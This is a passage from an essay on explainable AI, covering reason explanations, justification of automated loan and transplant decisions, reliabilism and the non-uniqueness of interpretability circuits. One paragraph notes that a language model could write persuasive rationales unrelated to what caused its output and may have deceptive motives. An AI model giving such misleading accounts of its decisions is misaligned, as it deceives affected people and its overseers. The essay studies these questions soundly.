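Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, want reasons for a different purpose, which is to let people be responsible for decisions based on a network's advice. They think a person should usually be responsible when such a decision wrongs somebody, but people are responsible for what they do only if they are in a position to know what they are doing.

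Their example is a personnel manager, Herbert, who uses a hiring system. The system recommends rejecting April, a Black applicant, because of her race and gender. A trustworthy body has accredited the system, so Herbert has good grounds for believing it is unbiased, and he follows the recommendation. He knows he is rejecting April, but he has no way of knowing he is discriminating against her, so he isn't to blame for the discrimination. If nobody else could have foreseen the bias either, nobody is to blame for it.

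Herbert's position is even worse if he disagrees with the system. Suppose he has read the applications and put April in his top three because of her work experience, her grades at Yale and her foreign language, but the system leaves her out. The system may be biased, or it may have detected that people with this combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. In that case, strengths that would each be a good reason to hire April are together a reason not to. Without an explanation, Herbert can't tell which is true, so his decision is arbitrary whether or not he follows the system. If he followed it only when its choices matched his own, there would be no point in having it.

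Baum and colleagues conclude that Herbert needs the system's motivating reasons, which may rest on mistakes. A person can eat spinach because she thinks it is a good source of iron, even though it isn't. If the system marked April down for having little work experience, Herbert can check her application to see whether he or the system has the facts wrong.

Herbert and the system may also agree on the facts and disagree about what follows from them. Suppose both have the information that April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. The system no longer counts the degree in April's favour, and it also counts the bribe against her as a sign of poor character. Herbert, who has few scruples, thinks that a rich and well-connected family would be good for the company. If he is told only that the system would have recommended April had her mother not paid the bribe, he learns something true, but he can't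 tell whether the bribe cancelled the value of the degree, counted against April, or did both. He agrees with the system that the bribe cancels the degree's value, but not that it should count against her.

A bank or employer could use altered applications to test whether a fact only cancels another or also counts against a candidate in its own right. Suppose a candidate's mother tried to bribe Yale, but the candidate studied elsewhere. The attempted bribe will lower the candidate's score if it counts in its own right, but not if it only cancels the value of a Yale degree. LIME's linear model cannot show the difference because it cannot represent one fact cancelling another. Baum and colleagues suggest LIME as a starting point, but they would need a richer model of the system, which they leave to future research.

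They define motivating reasons by their function, so they think it makes sense to attribute reasons to a system. A piece of information is one of the system's reasons if it plays the right role in producing the recommendation, even if the system is not aware of it. They accept that a network may have nothing that deserves to be called a decision process, but say people can still produce good enough explanations by interpreting its behaviour from outside. This fits badly with their requirement that an explanation refer to information that actually contributed, and not to confabulations. If the reasons come only from an outsider's interpretation, Herbert may carefully weigh considerations that had nothing to do with the recommendation.

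### Graff's reply

Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, rejects Zerilli's arguments and those of Baum and colleagues. He divides theories of reason explanation into two families, which correspond roughly to the sides that Davidson and Anscombe took, and argues that neither applies to black-box models or to the methods used to explain them.

In the first family, reasons are causes or dispositions of the agent. Graff objects that a motivating reason involves a normative attitude, meaning that the agent takes something to count in favour of what she does, and that it is unclear how a model's causal states could amount to that. In the loan network, the value of 3 at h2 helped cause the refusal. A loan officer who refused the applicant because of the applicant's debt would also take the debt to be a good ground for refusing. If she learned that an employer had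 guaranteed it, she could see that she had made a mistake by her own standards. Nothing in max(0, −x1 + 2·x2) corresponds to having a standard and falling short of it.

Baum and colleagues can answer that the right functional role is enough. But if any information that helps determine an output counts as a reason, then a coin's weight is a vending machine's reason for rejecting a light coin. Dennett would not mind this, since he applied the intentional stance to thermostats. On that definition, though, "reason" means little more than "relevant cause", and an explanation by reasons gives Herbert nothing that a good causal explanation would not.

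In the second family, an explanation by reasons shows a decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's point of view. Graff argues that whoever gives the explanation must be able to accurately answer further questions about why the decision-maker thought it a good thing to do. These questions only make sense if the decision-maker has beliefs and concerns that we can recognise. A loan officer who is asked why high debts matter to her can reply that the bank would lose its depositors' money. Someone who asks why high debts matter to the loan network can only be told that training set the weights that way. Zerilli concedes much of this objection by remarking that these systems have rather trivial desires, because the desires are what would make the refusal look worthwhile.

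Graff concludes that causal explanations suit these systems better, and that describing their outputs in terms of reasons may give users false expectations and lead them to rely on the systems too much. This danger seems real, because an applicant who reads that the system "believed" she would not repay could easily assume that it had considered her circumstances and would have noticed anything unusual about them.

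Much of Zerilli's practical advice survives the objection. He says that an explanation is good enough if it is brief and predicts accurately, even if it never mentions beliefs. "The network relied on snow" meets that standard and exposes the fault in the wolf classifier just as well as "the network believed that snow indicates a wolf". But he loses part of the argument from equal treatment, which depended on networks being able to give the same kind of explanation as people.

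*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* raises a different objection to that argument. It denies that human and automated decisions are equally opaque, because people tend to adjust their later conduct to fit the reasons they give. A loan officer who tells one applicant that she refuses anyone with debts twice their income will feel some pressure to refuse the next person in that position, even if he is a friend. Her reason therefore helps others predict what she will do, partly because she stated it. Using LIME to explain a network's output, by contrast, does not change the network's next output.

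According to Utrecht University's *PhD defence Joris Graff*, Graff questions in his doctoral thesis, *Decision-makers without Reasons* (2026), whether current AI systems can carefully weigh values, norms and interests.

### Reasons inside single units

One way to answer Graff would be to find reasons in the network itself. In *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025) offer a method that attributes reasons to individual units and calculates the strength of those reasons. These are reasons for belief rather than reasons for action. For example, black clouds are a reason to believe that it will rain.

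The method starts with a set of situations, such as a collection of labelled inputs. A program runs the network on each one and records the value of a particular unit. The resulting list of numbers is the unit's reasons vector. The program then calculates how strongly the vector supports a statement A:

strength = ½ · log(new odds of A / old odds of A)

The program calculates the new probabilities by multiplying each situation's old probability by e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the unit's value in that situation, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. This makes situations in which the unit is very active much more probable.

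Here is the calculation for unit h2 of the loan network, with four invented borrowers who are equally probable to begin with:

| Borrower | Income | Debt | h2 | e^h2 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 20.1 | defaulted |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.7 | defaulted |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.7 | repaid |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | repaid |

The reasons vector is (3, 1, 1, 0). Let A be the statement that the borrower defaulted, with old odds of 1 to 1. The borrowers who defaulted now have a total of 22.8 and the others 3.7, so the new odds are about 6.1 to 1, and the probability of default has risen from 50% to 86%. The strength is half the natural logarithm of 6.1, or about 0.9. The same vector can support many other statements to different degrees, which suits units that respond to several unrelated things. To interpret a group of units, the program adds their vectors.

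Hornischer and Leitgeb first tested the method on LeNet, a classic network for recognising handwritten digits, using 1,024 labelled images as the situations. As expected, the output unit for each digit strongly supported the statement that the image showed that digit. They then chose 20 units in a hidden layer according to their reason strengths and pushed their values in the opposite direction. When they used the units that counted most strongly against the digit in the image, the network's correct answer became incorrect every time, for every digit except 1. They also tried the much harder task of making the network output a particular wrong digit, and succeeded about 60% of the time for seven of the ten digits.

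They repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, which classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Changing ten of the 896 values in the last layer turned 97.9% of its correct "positive" answers into "negative", and a similar change turned 98.6% of its correct "negative" answers into "positive". These results are weaker evidence than the 60% with LeNet, where the change had to produce one particular wrong answer out of nine. Qwen had only two possible answers, so anything that made one less likely made the other more likely. The last layer is also so close to the output that changing it reveals little about the earlier steps.

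Hornischer and Leitgeb also used the method to train a second LeNet so that its output units would be stronger reasons for the right digits. Both versions were over 99% accurate on ordinary images. The researchers then added noise designed to fool the networks. At the highest noise level they report, the new version got 44.6% right, compared with 27.1% for the ordinary one.

The method measures whether a unit's activity is good evidence for something. Suppose the first two borrowers in the table had repaid and the other two had defaulted. The strength would then be −0.9 instead of 0.9, so h2 would be a reason to believe that a borrower repaid. Yet the weights and the values of h2 would be the same, and the network would treat every applicant as before. The unit gives whoever reads it a reason to believe something, just as black clouds give an observer a reason to expect rain without expecting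 it themselves. The interventions also show that some of these units help cause the output, but Graff can accept all of this and still ask where in the network anything takes a high debt to count in favour of refusing.

Hill and Poggiolesi (2025) use "reason" in yet another sense in *Explaining with Reasons*. They draw on a tradition from Aristotle to Bolzano and Frege, in which an explanation gives the reasons why its conclusion is true, and apply it to machine learning classifiers. Reasons in this sense connect truths, so they don't require an agent who acts on them.

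### Systems that answer objections

Zerilli wrote about networks that sort and score, and Graff about models that classify. Unlike these, a language model can reply when someone asks it why. If a bank used one to decide on loans, a refused applicant could ask why her debts mattered. The model might write that people with such debts often default, that the bank has to protect its depositors, and that a default would leave her worse off too. Anyone can recognise these concerns, so the questions now have answers.

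But Graff asks for accurate answers, and a model trained on human writing could produce these sentences whatever had caused the refusal. Experiments are needed to test whether such statements match what produced the output. Zerilli assumed that the systems he discussed were too simple to have deceptive motives, which is much less safe to assume of a system that can write a persuasive defence of almost anything. In one respect, though, language models suit his approach better than parole networks do. If a user credits a model with concern for people in hardship, she can use Dennett's stance to check, because the concern should help her predict what the model does in quite different cases, including ones where nobody mentions hardship.

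The American philosopher Robert Brandom sets a different standard. He developed Wilfrid Sellars's idea of the space of reasons into an account of giving and asking for reasons as a social practice. A parrot can learn to say "red" when it sees something red, but it makes no claim, because saying it commits the parrot to nothing. A person who calls something red commits herself to its being coloured and not green. Other people keep track of her commitments and whether she is entitled to them. If someone shows that two of them conflict, she has to defend one or withdraw it. Similarly, a loan officer who says "your debt is too high" has to respond if the applicant replies that the debt is a student loan.

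In 2021 Bert Heinrichs and Sebastian Knell used Sellars and Brandom to ask whether AI systems such as recommender systems had already entered the practice of giving and asking for reasons. People treat the outputs as claims and draw further conclusions from them, but Heinrichs and Knell concluded that the systems were sophisticated tools because they did not follow the rules that bind people who make claims. *Making AI Intelligible* raises the earlier question of what an output means, which people have to know before they can ask for a justification. A loan applicant's score of −2.5 might mean that she will default, that people like her default more often than the bank would like, or that the bank should refuse her, and each meaning would need a different justification.

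Language models at least produce sentences that someone can challenge. Muhammad's *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose* applied Brandom's standard to one short answer from Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, on whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends, and found that the answer fell short. A single answer is very little evidence, especially since Brandom's standard is largely about what a speaker does after someone objects. A better test would be a long conversation with both good and bad objections. A model that withdrew its claim when it learned about the student loan would seem to be responding to a reason. If it also withdrew the claim because the applicant said her birthday was on a Tuesday, it would seem to be giving in to any objection.

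Even a model that passed this test might not be bound by what it had said. A minute later, in a new conversation with no record of the first, it could grant a loan to someone with exactly the same debts. The first applicant would complain to the bank, which would have to defend the inconsistency or correct it. At present, the commitments belong mainly to the people who use the model. A developer could change this by giving the model a record of its earlier rulings and requiring it to explain any departure from them. Brandom's standard concerns what a speaker does and how others treat it, so it does not exclude machines.

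People can also apply this standard without looking inside the speaker. Ground argued in 2025 that Wittgensteinians should not be troubled by black boxes, and a passage in Wittgenstein helps explain why they might not be. He imagined people who each have a box whose contents they call a "beetle", although nobody can look into anyone else's box. The word could have a use among them even if the boxes held different things, or nothing. Similarly, people learned to talk about each other's reasons without ever seeing a brain. To find out whether the manager dismissed his employee to save money, his colleagues would look at what he said beforehand, whom he kept on, and how he answered their questions.

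On this view, people can attribute reasons to a machine without examining its internals, but if its behavior shows no reasons, examining the internals will not supply them. Anyone who has read the loan network's three lines knows exactly how it works, yet the network still cannot respond to the applicant's objection that her debt is a student loan.

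## The view that justification does not need explanation

Babic and colleagues argue that people can justify a decision by giving normative reasons for it, even if nobody can say how a network reached it. For example, if an applicant who was refused a loan says that her debt is a student loan, a loan officer, unlike the network, can respond by looking up how often people with student loans default and deciding whether the refusal should stand.

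### From motives to good grounds

Someone who asks why a system turned her down expects to hear what motivated the decision, as she would from a person. Babic and colleagues say that LIME and SHAP give only approximations, not the motivating reasons they are supposed to provide. The approximations do not provide normative reasons either, because an automatic procedure for approximating scores does not check whether a factor ought to count. Interpretable models are often unavailable, so people are left to argue about whether the decision was a good one.

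Babic and colleagues don't regard justification without explanation as second best. Researchers at Stanford built a deep network that uses health records to predict whether a patient will die within 3 to 12 months. A hospital with such a system has to decide whether to tell patients the prediction, which could badly disrupt the life they have left. Knowing how the network calculated the prediction would not help the hospital decide.

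The argument leaves out causal explanations, which don't have to mention motives. It equates explaining a decision with stating motives, and Babic and colleagues think machines have no readily discernible motives and "are only useful or not useful". But learning that the wolf classifier relied on snow was a good reason not to use it. So some knowledge of causes may be needed to justify a decision, even if post hoc methods never reveal a motive.

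### The appeal judge

In American federal courts, an appeals judge usually accepts the facts as the trial court found them and looks for legal errors. She reviews the grounds in the trial judge's written opinion and does not try to find out what really moved him, even if he is a former prosecutor who tends to side with the police. Babic and colleagues point out that judges can reach the same result by different legal routes, and that a judge may not know his own motives. They would like people to review automated decisions in a similar way.

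But the trial judge wrote an opinion, while someone at the bank would have to write the grounds for the loan network's decision, and a clever employee could find respectable grounds for almost any refusal. Babic and colleagues accept that people can invent justifications, but reply that a stated ground at least gives others something to examine. If the bank says it refuses everyone whose debts are twice their income, a journalist can look for people with such debts who got loans.

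They also mention that, as an exception, evidence of a bribe would matter on appeal. A bribe undermines the decision even if the written opinion is flawless. The loan network could have a similar problem. If the ethnic make-up of the applicant's street had caused the refusal, the bank could still write that her debts were too high, and this might even be true. A reviewer who looked only at the written grounds would miss the discrimination. To avoid this, she needs to know enough about the causes to rule out the worst ones, though she doesn't need to know the whole mechanism.

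### Tom's place in the queue

In another of their examples, an automated system decides the order in which patients receive donated kidneys. Tom, a patient near the bottom of the queue, asks why he is there. Babic and colleagues would answer by comparing the benefits and drawbacks of putting him there with those of putting him elsewhere. They would consider how badly he needs a kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed, whether he could cope with major surgery, and how many years of good health he could expect compared with other patients. They might also insist that his race and religion must never count, whatever the consequences.

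They don't think a machine should do this weighing, at least for now, because the facts it can collect do not determine which moral principle should take priority. They also would not leave the question to a majority vote, since slavery, for example, was wrong however many people supported it.

They then describe a queue of 100 patients that would be very hard to justify. The first 50 places go to white patients in their fifties who are in poor health. The rest go to Black patients in their twenties who are in good health, including Tom in place 57. Someone might still defend the queue by saying that coin flips had decided everyone's position, so each patient had the same chance. Babic and colleagues think a random method could be acceptable for distributing scarce vaccines in an emergency but seems wrong for organs in ordinary circumstances.

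Another difficulty is that nobody should believe the coin-flip story without inspecting the procedure, because a random ordering would put all 50 white patients first only about once in 10^29 attempts. Babic and colleagues allow a justification to appeal to the outcomes, to the process that led to them, or to both. An appeal to outcomes may require no knowledge of how the system works, but an appeal to a fair process clearly requires some.

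Often people can get this knowledge without looking inside the network. Suppose a hospital treats the sickest flu patients first and discovers that it refuses Black patients four times as often as white ones. The white patients may be sicker, which would leave the policy intact. Or the hospital's measure of sickness may miss more cases among Black patients, which could well undermine the policy. Doctors could find out which is true by re-examining the patients the hospital refused. *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* notes that in 2019 Obermayer and colleagues detected biases in a system that was not explainable.

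### Medicines that worked before anyone understood them

Babic and colleagues require a system to be reliable as well as justifiable, and they compare reliable systems with the painkiller paracetamol, which people have trusted for decades although scientists still do not fully understand how it works. Doctors also prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew its mechanism, and they have used lithium to stabilise moods for half a century without being sure why it helps. People trust such drugs because of clinical trials and the agencies that review them. Babic and colleagues add that this trust depends on the agencies' reputation, and that nobody would trust an approved drug if the public thought the regulator did not care about patients' safety.

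Medicine also has many examples of convincing explanations that harmed patients. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible because they believed this made the cancer less likely to return, until a series of trials showed that it did not. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to help prevent cancer, but in one trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed and died of the disease more often than those who did not. The organisers stopped the trial early. A doctor who knew only the results of these trials would have treated patients better than one who knew only the theories.

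The comparison with drugs sets a higher standard than most networks have met. A drug trial measures what happens to people who take the drug, whereas an accuracy score usually compares predictions with existing records. The asthma rule, for example, was accurate for the existing records. A trial in which some hospitals used the pneumonia model to decide whom to send home would have revealed the danger, but patients could have died before anyone stopped it. Reading the rule revealed the danger without putting patients at risk.

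*Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* defends using unexplained medical systems, at least where the risks are lower, if they pass rigorous performance tests and an administrative body reviews them. Jocelyn Maclure argued in 2021 that unexplained systems cannot meet the standards of public justification in a liberal democracy. The paper replies that a state can give its reasons for permitting a tool without knowing how the tool works, as it already does with other products.

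Babic and colleagues also argue that understanding a system is not enough to make people trust it. They imagine a simple, transparent algorithm for allocating organs that weighs all the right factors but reduces a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. Anyone who reads the algorithm will trust it less. That is true, but the example also shows why being able to read an algorithm helps. If an opaque system had the same rule, few people would notice, because so few patients drive red sports cars that the rule would hardly affect the overall results.

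### What makes an unexplained result believable

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, give a philosophical account of why people may believe the results of computer simulations, which perform far too many steps for anyone to check. They start from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compared such a process to a reliable espresso machine. If the machine made a good cup today, its next cup will probably be good too, unlike that of an unreliable machine that made a good cup by luck.

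Durán and Formanek call their version computational reliabilism:

If S's believing p at time t results from m, then S's belief in p at t is justified.

Here S is a person, p is a statement about the results of a simulation, and m is a reliable simulation. S does not have to know the steps of m. Goldman's theory does not require S to have any evidence that m is reliable, either. Durán and Formanek think scientists should have such evidence, and that they should also be able to defend the methods that produced it. They list four sources:

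- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that a program correctly carries out the mathematics behind it, and validation compares its results with the world.
- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers build models with different structures and see whether they agree. Two simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy, one of individual people and one of populations linked by travel, agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak. The second predicted that 5% to 10% more of the population would be affected.
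- **A history of successes and failures.** Techniques that have worked in earlier simulations bring some credibility to new ones.
- **Expert knowledge.** Experts choose the assumptions and judge whether the results fall within a believable range.

Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge a rather weak source for most simulations because it can be idiosyncratic. They consider verification and validation stronger because these rely on mathematics. They do not offer a way to measure the strength of each source, and they admit that they cannot say where the chain of reliable methods ends.

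*Beyond transparency* (2025) extends the theory to algorithms in general and draws all its evidence of reliability from outside the algorithm. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) applies the theory to teams of people and AI systems. Complementarity usually means the team does better than the person or the system alone, and the paper treats it as one more sign of reliability.

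Some of these sources support a trained network less than they support a simulation. A programmer can check a simulation against the equations scientists wrote for it. Nobody wrote equations about borrowers for the loan network, and checking that it multiplies correctly doesn't show whether −1 is a good weight for h2. Agreement between networks can also mislead. Ten networks with different layouts, all trained on photographs of wolves in snow, might well agree in labeling a snowy field a wolf. Most of the evidence for a network's reliability therefore has to come from validation, which usually means a score on test cases.

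### Ninety-five right out of a hundred

Suppose a network predicts whether borrowers will repay and is right about 95 out of 100. That could be a good reason for a bank to use it, especially if the bank's loan officers are right about only 80. But the score applies equally to all 100 predictions, so the bank can't use it to find the five that are wrong.

The score does not even measure how often the bank's refusals are right. Suppose 2,000 people apply, of whom 100 would default and 1,900 would repay, and the network classifies 95% of each group correctly. It refuses 95 people who would default and 95 who would repay. Half of its 190 refusals are therefore mistakes, although it classifies 1,900 of the 2,000 applicants correctly.

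The figure also depends on which group of people the bank counts. Suppose the network is right about 882 of 900 salaried applicants and 68 of 100 self-employed ones. Its accuracy is 95% overall, 98% for salaried people and 68% for the self-employed. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) describes the same problem in comparisons between doctors and diagnostic systems. Researchers can compare them across the whole population, a local community, a protected group or patients with a particular disease. The results may differ, and there may be no obvious reason to prefer one group over another. For a self-employed applicant, 68% is more relevant than 95%. A group of self-employed people with student loans would resemble her even more closely, but it might contain only three people, too few for a useful score.

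A track record can therefore justify using a system without justifying each of its outputs. Robbins (2019) makes a similar point in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*. If the world's best heart surgeon left a sponge inside a patient and a nurse asked why, it would be absurd to answer that leaving it there was good because the best surgeon did it.

Reliabilists can reasonably reply that the surgeon's record is a good reason to trust her until someone finds the sponge. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* says that reliability provides "defeasible reasons", which further evidence can defeat. A loan officer with no other evidence should probably believe the network. When the applicant mentions her student loan, the officer has further evidence, but needs to know whether the network has already allowed for it. If the network's only inputs are income and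 total debt, it can't have. If it has thousands of inputs, including the applicant's bank statements, the officer may not be able to tell, and could easily count the loan twice or not at all.

For some outputs, nobody can calculate a score. Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, distinguishes outputs that people can check independently from those they cannot. If a system classifies a mole as cancerous, a biopsy will show whether it was right. If a system picks someone as the best candidate for a job, no test can confirm the choice, because reasonable people disagree about what makes a candidate good, and someone the employer rejected might have done better. Similarly, doctors can check a prediction that Tom's transplant will succeed, but they have no independent way to check whether his place in the queue is correct.

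Loans fall somewhere in between. A bank finds out whether the people it lends to repay, but it never finds out whether the people it refuses would have repaid, and refusals are the decisions someone is most likely to ask it to justify.

### Shortcuts and unfamiliar conditions

A network can also get a high score by relying on information that has little to do with the task. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues found that networks trained on chest X-rays could recognise which hospital an image came from, and that pneumonia detectors often did worse on images from other hospitals. Recognising the hospital helps a network predict pneumonia if the disease is much more common at one hospital than another.

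Suppose 90 out of 100 X-rays from one hospital show pneumonia, and only 10 out of 100 from a second hospital do. A network that has learned nothing about lungs can be right 180 times out of 200 by labeling every image from the first hospital "pneumonia" and every image from the second "healthy." If the engineers test it on new X-rays from the same two hospitals, it will again score about 90%, because the new images are a fair sample of the conditions in which this shortcut works.

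Scoring the network on each hospital separately would reveal the shortcut, because the network gives every patient in a hospital the same answer. Engineers can therefore detect the shortcut without examining any weights, but only if they think to run that test. Causal explanations can suggest what to test, as LIME did when it highlighted the word "Posting" in explaining the religious-message classifier.

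Even a network without an obvious shortcut may fail when conditions change. Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, describe a network that replaced part of a climate model. It learned from the results of a slower physical model and was very accurate on test cases, but it failed when the sea surface was more than 4 °C warmer than in its training data. This is a serious weakness in a tool for studying a warming climate. The philosopher Suzanne Kawamleh argues that the network failed because it had no representation of the physical processes involved. Image classifiers similarly often misidentify familiar objects in unusual positions.

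AlphaFold 2, which predicts how proteins fold, largely escapes this problem, although it does not supply a simple theory of folding, which Marr thought might not exist. Buijsman and Durán cite researchers who think it works so well because scientists have an almost complete library of the shapes that single sections of proteins can take, so new cases rarely fall outside what it has learned. It can accurately predict the shape of a haemoglobin chain without its iron-containing part, a shape that would never exist on its own in nature. Biologists can rely on its predictions within the range of what it has learned without understanding how it works, but they have to know roughly where that range ends.

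Buijsman and Durán acknowledge that computational reliabilism does not specify how to combine different sources of evidence or how to determine the range of cases in which a model is reliable. Researchers have to work out both for each system. If the system changes, they may have to start again, just as an espresso machine's record is weaker evidence about its next cup after someone has replaced the pump.

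### Robbins's catch

In his 2019 paper, Robbins agrees with Babic and colleagues that the demand for an explanation should apply to a decision rather than to the person or system that made it. Some decisions do not need an explanation. A doctor who sends a patient for a biopsy may struggle to say why a mole looked suspicious, and Robbins sees no reason to demand more from a system that identifies cancerous moles better than doctors do. He also mentions Corti, which listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It detected them with 93% accuracy, compared with 73% for human operators, and on average 30 seconds sooner.

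But Robbins thinks a loan refusal does need an explanation, and he concludes that banks should not use machine learning to decide on loans. Suppose a system reports that it refused an applicant because she is short and lives in a neighbourhood where most people have dark skin. The bank can reject this explanation only if it already knows which considerations are acceptable. If it does know, he argues, it can write them into an ordinary program and has no need for machine learning.

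Babic and colleagues reply that people can know which considerations are acceptable without knowing how much each should count. A law school might agree to judge applicants only by college grades and admission test scores, but not know which combination of the two would identify the most talented students. Machine learning could find that combination from the records of earlier students.

This answers the claim that machine learning would be redundant, but it does not show that the school needs a network nobody can explain. With only two inputs, a simple formula might do just as well, and the school could publish it. Even if the school used a network, it could plot the decision for every combination of grades and test scores on one page. It ought to check that plot, because a system can combine acceptable considerations in an unacceptable way. For example, a network with bends like those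 in the loan network might rank some applicants lower for getting a higher test score.

The reply is harder to apply where deep networks are most useful. Nobody can list, pixel by pixel, the acceptable considerations for judging an X-ray. Doctors can say that signs of fluid in the lungs should count and the hospital's name should not, but the network receives both as patterns of light and dark, and the doctors would still have to find out which it had used.

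## Is there one true mechanism, and does knowing it help?

Different teams have given conflicting accounts of how the same network works, and thousands of conflicting explanations of one small network can pass the usual tests. Yet doctors who ask whether a network relied on signs of fluid or on the hospital's name assume that the question has one correct answer, and researchers who reverse-engineer networks usually assume the same about their circuits. Critics doubt that even a correct explanation would help anyone enough to justify the work of finding it.

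### Two loan networks with the same scores

Some differences between wiring diagrams are harmless. If someone swaps the loan network's two hidden units, along with their connections, the diagram changes but every score stays the same. The scores also stay the same if she triples the weights into h2 and divides its outgoing weight by three:

- h2 = max(0, −3·x1 + 6·x2)
- score = 2·h1 − ⅓·h2 + 0.5

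For the refused applicant, h2 is now 9 instead of 3, but a third of 9 is 3, so her score is still −2.5. Any positive number would work as well as three, so the same network has infinitely many diagrams. None of them changes the explanation, because the two hidden units still compare income and debt the same way.

A different network can also give the same scores by other steps:

score = 3·income − 4·debt + 0.5 + 2·max(0, debt − income) − max(0, income − 2·debt)

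This network starts with a simple weighted sum and then makes two corrections. The refused applicant gets −4.5 from the sum and 2 back from the first correction, for a total of −2.5. The two networks give the same result for every possible applicant, so a clerk could find out which one the bank used by opening the file, but not by entering incomes and debts.

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares a network whose signals loop back with one that is a simple chain. The two give the same outputs after a set delay, so no number of tests of those outputs can tell them apart. Recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials. He, Wu and colleagues also trained 30 networks to track whether they had seen an odd or even number of 1s. All 30 were always right, but the smallest group of hidden units that carried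 the answer had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

These results fit the view that each network has a definite mechanism, which researchers can find only by looking inside. That view is harder to defend when a researcher has full access to one network and still ends up with several answers.

### Forty-five thousand readings of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) chose networks small enough that they could check nearly every candidate explanation. Their main example has two hidden layers of three units each and computes "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

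They first looked for circuits by trying every way of deleting units and connections, and found 85 that still got every answer right. They then listed the ways to read each circuit's units as logical operations such as AND and OR. An average of 536 readings per circuit fitted the activity, or about 45,500 in all. Even a single unit can have two readings. Suppose it adds two inputs, so that its value is 0, 1 or 2. A researcher who counts values above 0.5 as "on" will call the unit OR, but with a cutoff of 1.5 will call it AND.

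They then worked in the other direction, starting from a recipe and looking for units that carry out its steps. One recipe for exclusive or is "at least one input is 1, but not both". Another is "the first is 1 and the second is not, or the other way round". To test a match between units and steps, the team copied activity from a run on one input into a run on another, as in the swap that made Haiku answer "Sacramento", and checked that the output changed as the recipe predicted. They tested two recipes, and both had matches that passed perfectly, 159 in total.

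Larger networks made the problem worse. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, but only up to about four operations. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may be different, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in them should show why.

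Some of these explanations pass only because the tests are weak. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), another paper from Méloux's group, gives an example. Two units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Deleting either unit alone leaves the output unchanged, so A alone and B alone both pass as complete circuits. But if a researcher forces A to 1 when the input is 0, the network outputs 1, while the circuit with only B predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, so only the circuit with both units passes both tests. The paper shows that adding tests can shorten the list of perfect explanations but never lengthen it. In a large network, though, nobody knows beforehand which tests will separate the competing explanations.

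*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) looked for the same problem in three small language models. The interpretability company Goodfire had reported that removing 18 units made a larger model answer a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Simba" instead of "Scar". Yavuz wrote similar two-step questions, picked 12 units for each, and tested all 4,096 combinations of those units by replacing their values with those from a run on the first step alone, whose answer in the riddle is Simba. Replacing all 12 made the model prefer the first-step answer in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing 12 random units never did. In 17 of those 28 cases, replacing either of two groups with no units in common was enough to produce this change.

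This need not mean there are two rival mechanisms. Yavuz found that the units' effects mostly add up. Suppose the answer changes once the score has moved by 4 points, and each of the 12 units moves it by 1. Then any four units are enough to change the answer, and the 12 can be divided into three separate groups that each "cause" the change. All three groups are covered by the same description, that each unit contributes about a point.

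In another, more worrying experiment, he found 12 units in a small model that seemed to matter for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random units had almost no effect. But replacing their values with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing. The values were nearly the same for every question, so they probably carried no information about Paris in particular. A researcher who ran only the comparison with random units could have reported finding a capital-city circuit.

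Researchers disagree about whether the different circuits they find for one task in a language model do the same job. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that they were interchangeable in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that an analyst could reasonably make either way, and found circuits that were not interchangeable. If the second result holds up, the explanation a company files with a regulator could depend on the choices its analyst made.

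### Three accounts of how networks combine shuffles

There are 120 ways to rearrange five cards, and doing any two in a row has the same effect as doing a single one of the 120. In mathematics, a group is a set of operations that combine like this and can all be undone. Adding hours on a clock is another example. Several teams have trained small networks to give the result of combining two members of a group, then tried to work out how the networks do it.

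Chughtai, Chan and Nanda concluded in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) that the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix (a square table of numbers), multiplies the two matrices, and picks the rearrangement whose matrix fits the result. The angle method for clock addition is a special case of this method. Stander and colleagues studied the same kind of network in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and concluded that it works by elimination. On their account, a typical unit is inactive if the combined rearrangement moves, say, card 2 to position 4. When the unit is active, it favours all the answers that don't make that move, and many such units together rule out all but one answer.

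Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had described single units correctly but had not explained how the units work together. The matrices shuffle a small set of points among themselves, just as the rearrangements shuffle the cards. A unit built on these points has both the property Chughtai's team noticed and the one Stander's team did.

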